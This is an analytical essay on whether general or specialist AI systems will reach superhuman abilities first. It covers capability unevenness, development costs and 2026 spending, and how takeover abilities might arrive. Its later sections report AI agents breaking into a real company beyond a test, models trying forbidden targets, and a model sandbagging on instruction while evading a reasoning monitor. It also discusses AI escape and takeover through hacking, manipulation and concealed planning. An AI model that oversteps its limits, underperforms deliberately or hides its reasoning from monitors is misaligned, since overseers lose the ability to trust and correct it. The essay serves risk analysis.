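Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

Astra's gains over Sol fit the contingent explanation better. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%, though there was plenty of room to improve. OpenAI also says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with Sol's 18.1%. General improvement may also have contributed, since a small increase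 in ability can change scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others.

The contingent explanation is that unevenness comes mainly from training data and rewards. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner credits automatic marking for the rapid progress in mathematics and programming. One of her contrasting examples is arranging a child's summer camps around dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going. This takes no great intellect, but it would be hard to define a reward for doing it well. Rewards can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astra does poorly on AutomationBench, which comes with a way of marking the work.

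ARC-AGI-3 shows how much memory can matter. Astra is also much better than Sol at finding particular passages in very long texts. It scores 96.3% to Sol's 73.8% on the hardest version of OpenAI's test of this ability, which uses up to a million tokens. But some of the knowledge a job requires is not written down. Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of a research centre at Georgetown University, and who has to deal with awkward websites and out-of-date instructions and know whom to ask for an exception. A longer memory is little help to a model that has never had access to this knowledge.

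Poor perception used to explain many of the strangest failures. In late 2024, the best models could answer about half of the GPQA questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When a group of AI agents tried to sell merchandise online, Google's Gemini reported bugs in the web shop, most of which were its own misclicks. This weakness has since shrunk a lot. Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 76.9% for Sol, and reading sheet music also depends largely on perception.

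Toner adds two causes that have less to do with the model itself. In some settings, such as war or the open internet, opponents try to make the model fail. Other jobs need hands, or years of tinkering with equipment. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also says he finds AI research tools more useful than shopping agents, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. The risk of harm limits how far people will rely on a model more than it limits what the model can do, and an AI system acting without permission might be less careful than people are.

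### Whether the gaps are closing

The weakest scores have recently risen fastest. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 22.4% for Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, while its GPQA score was only 1.4 points higher. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, gained another 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It also gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks on which its predecessor had scored 59.3%.

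This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Sol had already scored 94.6% on GPQA, so Astra could not have gained much there however good it was at science. Researchers also replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones, so the tests in use will always include some with low scores, even if models become equally good at everything. To measure whether the gaps are closing, researchers would need to track the same tasks for several years and compare each score with the best human performance.

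In late 2025, Mollick argued in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the frontier of AI abilities would change shape as models improved but stay uneven, and he named memory as a weakness that had improved very little. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that memory within a long task has improved a lot since then, though they don't test whether a model can learn a job over months. His argument that a system is only as useful as its worst part has held up better. One remaining weakness can stop a model from taking over a task even if it does the rest brilliantly.

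Toner likewise argues that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. She accepts that it could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive long before then. She objects to forecasters who extend a smooth curve to its end and ignore the order in which abilities arrive. Some people expect the unevenness to disappear once AI can automate AI research, because it could then repair its own weaknesses. Toner does not claim they are wrong. An automated researcher could write new training tasks and checkers much faster than people do, but it would have more trouble with business strategy or laboratory skills, where feedback takes months or years.

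Her forecast has held up well overall but less well in its details. Weak perception and memory explained many of the failures people laughed at in 2025, and both have improved quickly. Models are still unreliable at long office tasks, and the tests that companies publish barely cover the hardest cases on her list, such as managing a roomful of people with conflicting aims.

A general model can therefore surpass people in one field at a time. Even if the first system to surpass people in each field is a general model, these advances could come years apart.

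A model can sometimes fill a gap in its abilities by writing its own tools. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could run code, and it built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, added one for combat and another to predict the patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. This worked because the maze had fixed rules that Astra could discover and turn into code, which would be harder to do for Georgetown's finance office.

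## Where the money goes, and why

Part of general models' lead in mathematics may come from the computing power behind them, which costs money. If investors mostly fund general models, those models could reach many superhuman abilities first, even in fields where a specialist system with the same budget would do better.

### Barnett's cost argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett looked back at Drexler's report on AI services and concluded that it had neglected foundation models. He had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task and automate the cheapest tasks first. That made sense when training budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018, but Barnett thought it would be extremely wasteful once each task needed a huge training run.

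In his hypothetical example, automating any single task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, would cost $1 trillion. A general model would cost $999 billion, and adapting it to each task would cost another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Each from scratch | General model plus adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

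With the general model, companies would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything, a single large jump of the kind Hanson thinks is rare. Barnett accepted that the real change would be less abrupt, because general ability comes in degrees. He guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks.

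His example is one case of a simple rule. Let *F* be the cost of the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *s* the cost of building a specialist for one task from scratch. For *n* tasks, the general route costs *F* + *na* and the specialist route costs *ns*. If *s* is greater than *a*, the general route is cheaper when

*n* > *F*/(*s* − *a*).

With Barnett's numbers the right-hand side is 1, so the general route is cheaper for any number of tasks above one.

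The answer is very different if, for example, the general model costs $1 billion, a specialist $10 million and an adaptation $1 million. The general route is then cheaper only for more than 111 tasks. A company that needed ten tasks would pay $100 million for ten specialists, or $1.01 billion for a general model and ten adaptations.

The general route can be much cheaper in the long run and still produce results later. Suppose that, with the illustrative numbers, two developers spend money at the same rate. When each has spent $1 billion, the general developer has a model it has not yet adapted to any task, while the specialist developer has finished 100 tasks. They have covered the same number of tasks once each has spent about $1.11 billion. By $2 billion, the general developer has covered 1,000 tasks and the specialist developer 200. Specialist systems would therefore be first at about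 a hundred tasks.

Real tasks also differ in cost, so the test is whether the total saving across all of them, Σ(*s*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ), exceeds *F*. One very expensive task could be enough. Ngo's example of a chief executive is a good candidate, since nobody knows how to train a system for that job from scratch at any price. Weather forecasting is at the other extreme. Training GraphCast took some 21,500 chip-hours, or about $65,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

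### What the argument assumes

Adaptation is cheap only if skills transfer. If each adaptation in the illustration cost $9 million instead of $1 million, the general route would save money only if it covered more than 1,000 tasks. Barnett was also writing about adequate performance, which is a lower standard than surpassing the best human. QUEEN and LoGos were cheap to build, but nobody has shown what it would cost to make a language model as strong as the best chess and Go engines.

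The argument also depends on one general model being able to serve every task. A model trained mostly on text may be a poor starting point for forecasting the weather or controlling a robot. If the economy needed three foundation models instead of one, the shared cost would roughly triple, and so would the number of tasks needed to justify it.

The weakest assumption is that specialists must start from scratch. Once one company has paid for a general model, a second can rent or download it, so the second compares *s* with *a* plus the price of access. Barnett expected most important AI systems to be modified versions of a few base models, specialised to provide particular services. His argument therefore counts strongly against specialists trained from scratch, but it supports adapted specialists about as well as it supports general models.

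### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

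Not all of this money is for general models. Data centres also run search engines, advertising and ordinary business software, and cloud customers can use them to train specialist systems. Amazon's total includes a lot besides computing, as its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

The revenue of the companies that sell general models is a more direct measure of demand. These are the third-quarter figures for the two leading independent developers:

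| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's are less certain, because they come from people who had seen a private presentation to investors. The revenue figure is from the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the loss is from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so part of the gap in revenue comes from accounting.

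Anthropic's filing also gives a rough idea of the shared cost *F*. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, compared with $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. If a weather model like GraphCast cost $10 million, including salaries and failures, that $5.93 billion would pay for almost 600 of them. For tasks that cheap, present costs look much more like those in the illustration than those in Barnett's example.

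A general developer can still recover such a large shared cost because it sells the same model to many industries. The number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic also has a reason to spend that has little to do with current customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Under such a plan, skill at AI research is worth more than skill in any other field because it could lower the cost of developing the others.

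### The best-funded specialist

Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun off in 2021 to design drugs, shows how much a specialist company can raise. It raised $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, a round that The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* describes as the largest financing in AI drug discovery up to then. It raised another $5 billion that November (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*), for a total of $7.7 billion.

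Anthropic listed its shares in the same week and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 16 times what Isomorphic raised. This comparison is fairer than one between Isomorphic's funding and the technology companies' capital spending, because both sums are money that investors put into one company at one time. By the rough calculation applied earlier to Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, a general developer with 16 times a specialist's budget can match the specialist if about 6% of the developer's spending benefits every task.

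The real gap in AI spending is probably wider, since Isomorphic also pays for laboratory work and preparations for clinical trials. But comparing two companies leaves out the specialist systems that large drug companies and Google DeepMind build with their own money, as well as Isomorphic's income from partners. Eli Lilly, for instance, paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront and could pay up to $1.7 billion more if the research succeeds.

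Isomorphic's funding is not yet evidence that it has built a superhuman drug designer. The company reports that its system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a test of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. The Pharma Letter notes that nobody outside the company has replicated these results. Isomorphic hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of 2025 but later moved the date to the end of 2026, according to ARY News' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). It was still preparing for the trials when it announced the November round.

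Isomorphic Labs' system is also less purely specialist than AlphaFold. The company said it combines its simulation models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biology (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). If those agents run on a general language model, the best-funded specialist company in the field is building something similar to Anthropic's protein-design set-up.

A specialist mathematics company competes directly with general developers, who will spend millions of dollars on one famous problem and already train their models heavily on mathematics. A specialist materials science company is closer to Isomorphic's position, because it can make and measure samples that no general developer has.

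### What favours specialists

Barnett thought running costs were the main reason for AI systems to specialise at all, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one that does a single job. He expected a chief executive to benefit from extreme breadth and a translator to need much less of it. Suppose each use costs *g* with the general model and *r* with the specialist. The specialist is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds

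(*s* − *a*)/(*g* − *r*).

With the illustrative costs above and a saving of one cent per use, that takes 900 million uses. A company that processes invoices for thousands of businesses might reach that number. Nobody will ever need 900 million proofs of open problems, so running costs are little help in predicting which system will produce the first one.

General developers are also cutting their prices. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices and entering data, at half the price of two of its other models. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did.

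Data that competitors cannot obtain gives specialists a more durable advantage. When it raised money in May, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said its approach has "proprietary AI and data at the core". It has not published IsoDDE's code, and academic groups are struggling to copy it. Buntz (2026) reports in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* that several open programs now roughly match AlphaFold 3, which is a generation behind IsoDDE. A general developer would have to buy data like Isomorphic's or repeat the experiments that produced it. Google may be an exception, because its parent company, Alphabet, is a major investor in Isomorphic, and Demis Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind.

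Regulation by sector favors specialist systems, but only weakly. A regulator that approves a medical product for a stated use will find a narrow system easier to test than one that can do almost anything, and may want a new review whenever the developer changes the model. But a company can put a general model inside a narrow product and keep that version fixed. Approval also comes after the ability appears, so an AI could design better drugs than any chemist for years before a regulator cleared the first of them.

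Open-weight models help adapted specialists most. A company that downloads one pays nothing towards *F*, so adapting it beats starting from scratch even for a single task, as long as *a* is less than *s*. Barnett may be right in predicting that a developer whose model had a hundredth of the leader's computing power behind it would have almost no market share, but a free model doesn't need customers to be a useful base. AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, which suggests that a specialist can start close to it.

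### Whether the money is evidence

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and customers would not pay that much if the product weren't useful. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and payments to partners. So its sales don't depend on pricing the service below what it costs to run.

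Those sales mostly show that general models are good at programming and office work. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) attributes the company's rise to its early focus on training models for coding. Customers will also pay for merely competent work if it is fast and cheap. High revenue is therefore weak evidence that a general model will be the first to beat the best chemists or strategists.

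Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and is due to receive about $114.5 billion from it. The same dollar can appear as an investment in Anthropic, as Amazon's revenue and then as Amazon's capital spending, so adding these figures together would overstate outside demand.

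The forecast that general models will reach superhuman abilities first could be partly self-fulfilling. Investors who believe it give developers of general models the money to hire researchers and reserve chips years ahead. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and says that computing power bought at short notice currently costs significantly more than computing power reserved in advance. A specialist company without long contracts may have to pay those higher prices. If it then fell behind, observers could easily blame its specialised approach when the cause was a shortage of chips.

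Spending more can't make skills transfer between tasks that have too little in common, and it doesn't guarantee a profit. In a discussion of the economics of AI published by Epoch AI, one speaker pointed out that developers usually need a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of an innovation, but users of language models quickly switch to whichever is best. Each developer therefore keeps spending to avoid falling behind, even if the returns are poor.

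Investors have begun to worry about those returns. The four technology companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had fallen by 70% in a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same rate as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Fitzgerald still expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

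If funding for general models fell sharply, developers of specialists like GraphCast would suffer least, because their models cost little to train. Companies that adapt general models could also continue, but they would have to build on older ones.

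## Whether takeover abilities would arrive together or one by one

In his 2014 book "Superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains what each would be for:

| Ability | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
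| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Escaping human control and stealing money, hardware and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

Bostrom called these abilities "superpowers" and set a much higher standard than beating the best human experts. An AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Whether it does depends partly on who else has good AI. A system that could break into any ordinary network would have no hacking superpower if the defenders had equally capable AI.

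### Which abilities an AI would need jointly

An AI would probably not need all six abilities, because several serve the same purpose. Either hacking or social manipulation could free it from human control, and either hacking or economic productivity could supply money. It could get weapons through technology research or by manipulating the people who already command them. Strategy is the hardest to replace, since something has to decide how to use the other abilities.

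One ability can also produce others. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that uses its skill at AI research to build its own social skills. In his takeover scenario, an AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and develops whatever superpowers it lacks. It then plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only at the end. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* added that an AI could use social manipulation to get human researchers to improve it. An AI with a lot of money might need only ordinary human persuasiveness to do the same.

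If that reader is right, an AI may need one ability at a superhuman level and the others only at the level of a competent professional. A chess engine has no other abilities. A general model that became superhuman at hacking would already write and plan reasonably well, so it would be more dangerous than a specialist with the same hacking skill.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that great intelligence would bring great power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. His objection is a reason to examine what particular abilities can do instead of assuming that power follows from intelligence in general.

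### Three meanings of "together"

Abilities could arrive together in the sense that they become superhuman at about the same time. It could also mean that one system, meaning one set of trained weights, has all of them, or that a single planner, human or AI, can use all of them for one purpose.

AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 appeared about three years apart, but they are separate programs and no planner combined them. In Anthropic's protein-design campaign, Claude directed several specialist models that remained separate systems. A single system can also have abilities that only some of its users can access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and older models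 answer those requests instead.

To seize power, an AI would need to coordinate these abilities, and coordination is almost automatic when one system has them all. The dates when the abilities arrive matter because they determine how long people have to prepare between the first dangerous ability and the last.

### An illustration of the timing

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose an index of general AI ability rises by *g* points a year, and four abilities become superhuman at different levels of the index. If those levels are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ points, the arrival dates have a standard deviation of σ/*g* years. For four such dates, the expected gap between the first and the last is

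2.06 × σ/*g*.

If σ is 10 points and the index gains 15 points a year, the standard deviation of the dates is eight months and the expected gap is about 16 months.

Suppose that four separate research efforts produce the abilities, and that their arrival dates have a standard deviation of five years. The expected gap between the first and last arrivals is then 2.06 × 5, or about ten years.

The two results differ only because of the assumed standard deviations. If the levels had a standard deviation of 40 points instead of 10, the gap for the single index would be five and a half years. A general model would therefore gain the takeover abilities together only if its overall ability rises quickly compared with the spread of levels, and nobody has measured that spread for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

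In a 2021 discussion with Ngo and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that making fewer errors per step could bring very large gains in programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion, because all of them involve long chains of reasoning. If so, these abilities may arrive close together. But uneven training data and rewards could spread them out.

The expected gap also depends on the assumption that the dates are independent. Separate research efforts use the same kinds of chips and borrow one another's methods, so their dates are probably correlated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.75, the expected gap would halve to about five years.

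The illustration also assumes steady progress. If the first ability were AI research, and it tripled the speed at which the index rose, the expected 16-month gap would shrink to between five and six months. Including six abilities instead of four would have a smaller effect, lengthening the expected gap on the single index to about 20 months.

### The order in which models met danger thresholds

OpenAI's safety ratings provide some real dates. The company tracks three categories of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development.

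| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, as a precaution | Critical | Below High |

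OpenAI predicted the second change in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and said it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". The first model to get that rating was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model with the same precautions, so the adapted specialist's lead was short.

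Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and used them to run commands on the host computer.

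Biology was the first ability to reach the High level, but cybersecurity was the first to reach Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of the four current biology tests for that level.

OpenAI's models reached High in biology and High in cybersecurity almost seven months apart. In the illustration, two abilities on the single index would arrive that close together about 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for two separate research efforts. This is only weak evidence for the single index, because a gap can be measured only once models have crossed both thresholds, which leaves out long gaps that are still open. AI self-improvement, for instance, was still below High more than a year after biology reached it. OpenAI's models are also nearly all general, so their dates don't show how far apart separate specialists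 would arrive.

Anthropic has found a similar pattern. It calls Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws. But Anthropic decided that the model had crossed neither its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons nor its threshold for speeding up AI research.

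Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic about biology. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but graders have never given any team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

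### Why thresholds are imperfect evidence

The thresholds are set at different levels of skill, so the dates don't show when models passed the best people at each ability. A model reaches High in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, which takes far less skill than the best biologists have. Critical in cybersecurity is much closer to superhuman.

Even one category, such as biology, can contain very different abilities, so a single date for the whole category hides the differences between them. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 55.8% on troubleshooting virology experiments, while 36 experts averaged 22.1%. But it scored 41.4% on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, below the 80th-percentile expert score of 54%.

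A precautionary rating shows when a company became worried, which may be before the ability arrived. Test scores can make an ability seem to arrive later than it did. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might reveal more ability.

A model could also hide an ability deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test is not evidence that it hides abilities of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. The two Anthropic products pose a related problem, because they suspect more often than other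 recent Claude models that they are being tested.

Companies also change their definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in August. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A model could cross a threshold, or fail to, because the company had moved the threshold.

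The self-improvement rating is particularly hard to check. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 report with no outside evaluators. One test for a Critical rating is whether AI has greatly shortened the time needed for a "generational" improvement in models, but OpenAI has not said how to measure one.

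The biggest omission is that OpenAI has no category for persuasion or strategy. Its three categories correspond roughly to hacking, intelligence amplification and part of technology research on Bostrom's list. General models have already out-persuaded experts in text conversations, but no date in the table reflects that. A model could also become superhuman at strategy without its rating changing in any category.

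### If specialists arrive first

Specialist systems would probably give people more warning. If four abilities arrived over ten years, they would come more than three years apart on average. Over 16 months, the average gap would be between five and six months, about as long as AISI took to build its hardest hacking test.

Specialist systems are also easier to control separately. A government could keep a hacking system and a protein-design system in different institutions with different staff, so anyone who stole one would not also get the other.

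But a single ability might be enough for a takeover. In the 2021 discussion, Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while it was still far from fully general. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends. He was much less comfortable with one designing nanomachinery (molecular-scale machines) that factories built from proteins could make. He called these "different orders of problem" and thought only the nanomachinery offered a path to decisive power.

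The number of superhuman abilities an AI has is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An AI that surpassed people in a dozen branches of mathematics could be less dangerous than one that surpassed them only at designing weapons.

But a specialist designer wouldn't do much damage by itself. It would produce designs on request, and someone would still have to choose a purpose, order the materials and run the laboratory. The danger comes from its user, who could be a person or a more general AI and might need only ordinary competence at everything else.

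A reader of *Superintelligence 8* gave another example, an AI that could only buy and sell shares but might gather a large part of the world's wealth. A second reader answered that governments would close the electronic markets and make people trade in person before they tolerated that. This is a good reply for share trading, because the AI depends on a system that people can shut down. Shutting down a system would not stop a self-spreading biological weapon that someone had already released.

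### If general models arrive first

In a general model, one system controls all the abilities from the start. OpenAI's second condition for rating a model Critical in cybersecurity is that it can devise a new kind of attack from a broad goal, which takes both hacking and planning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. They chose this target outside the test without a separate planner.

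The theft or escape of a general model would also be more serious than that of a specialist. Fable and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who copied the underlying weights could get the model's hacking and biology skills together. If those skills were in separate specialist models, a thief would have to steal both models to get them.

People may also find it harder to see a general model combine its abilities. Separate systems have to exchange messages, which people can read, while a single model can do some of its reasoning without writing anything down. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. But when OpenAI told Astra to solve harder mathematics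 problems secretly during programming work, a monitor that could see all of Astra's reasoning and actions always detected it.

The best argument for a single system is that its developer has to get only one set of goals right. In OpenAI's simulations of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden targets in 56% of runs. Astra never tried, although it is a much better hacker. So a model can become both more capable and less inclined to misuse its abilities. OpenAI later cautioned that Astra's lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that it is reliable in other settings. A mistake in a general model's goals would also affect all of its abilities at once, instead of being confined to one specialist.

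A general model could still become superhuman at one thing years before another, which would give people some warning. But Yudkowsky expected an AI planning a takeover to hide its intentions and wait while its chance of success improved. In that case the first ability would arrive with no visible effect, and people would have to find it through testing and act before the AI had everything it needed.

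### If an agent brings separate abilities together

A single tool-using agent can combine abilities that arrived years apart. Suppose specialist systems become superhuman at hacking in 2027, persuasion in 2030 and weapons design in 2033, but no agent can coordinate them well until 2034. One agent can then use all three abilities in 2034, although the only new development that year is a better planner. People who had watched only for new superhuman abilities would be unprepared.

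If the good planner arrives first, it can use each specialist as soon as that specialist appears. This is closer to what has happened so far, since general agents can already run specialist programs for protein design. In this case, the specialists' arrival dates accurately show what the agent can do.

Abilities that an agent gets from outside tools are easier to take away than those in its own weights. The owner of a protein-design model could refuse the agent access, or require a person to approve every request. These controls work only for tools that people can't download freely, and many scientific tools are public.

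Drexler rejects the assumption that a collection of AI services would naturally behave as one agent. Different services can have different goals, and game theory offers no standard way to merge those goals. Users can ask a rival service for a second opinion, which they couldn't do if all the services were a single agent. He adds that a system with fixed behaviour can't negotiate with other systems or adapt to help them with a plot.

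Drexler shows that separate services need not unite, but he accepts that people could combine them into a single general agent, and that dangerous agents could emerge unintentionally. Customers have good reasons to want one assistant that can use every tool. The agents that coordinate tools today also run on general language models, which can negotiate and adapt. Drexler's safeguards would work best if different developers built the services and if people, not another AI, decided which advice to follow.

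### Building only narrow tools

Some people would prevent these abilities from arriving together by not building such general systems. In his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human", Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wanted developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these, and governments to enforce this partly by limiting computing power. Suleyman similarly prefers superintelligence in one domain at a time.

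This approach would keep many of the benefits of specialist systems, such as AlphaFold's protein structures and GraphCast's forecasts. It would also make it much harder for one AI to acquire every ability on Bostrom's list. But it would offer little protection against a single dangerous ability. A program that only designs pathogens is still a specialist system, so governments would need separate rules for the most dangerous fields.

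Regulators would also have to look beyond a product's advertised purpose. GPT-Rosalind is for biology, but it kept most of its parent model's general ability. A rule based on advertised purpose would allow it, while a rule based on how general the underlying model is might ban most specialist systems adapted from general models. And if general agents remained legal, they could use the permitted specialist systems as tools.

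OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI would base them mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

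A general limit works best if dangerous abilities arrive at similar levels. In the earlier example of four abilities on a single index, if regulators cap the index 10 points below the average level at which the abilities become superhuman, each has about a 16% chance of arriving below the cap. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about half. Regulators could lower the cap, but that would block more harmless uses. They could instead add a test for each dangerous ability, which is practical for hacking but much harder for long-term strategy.
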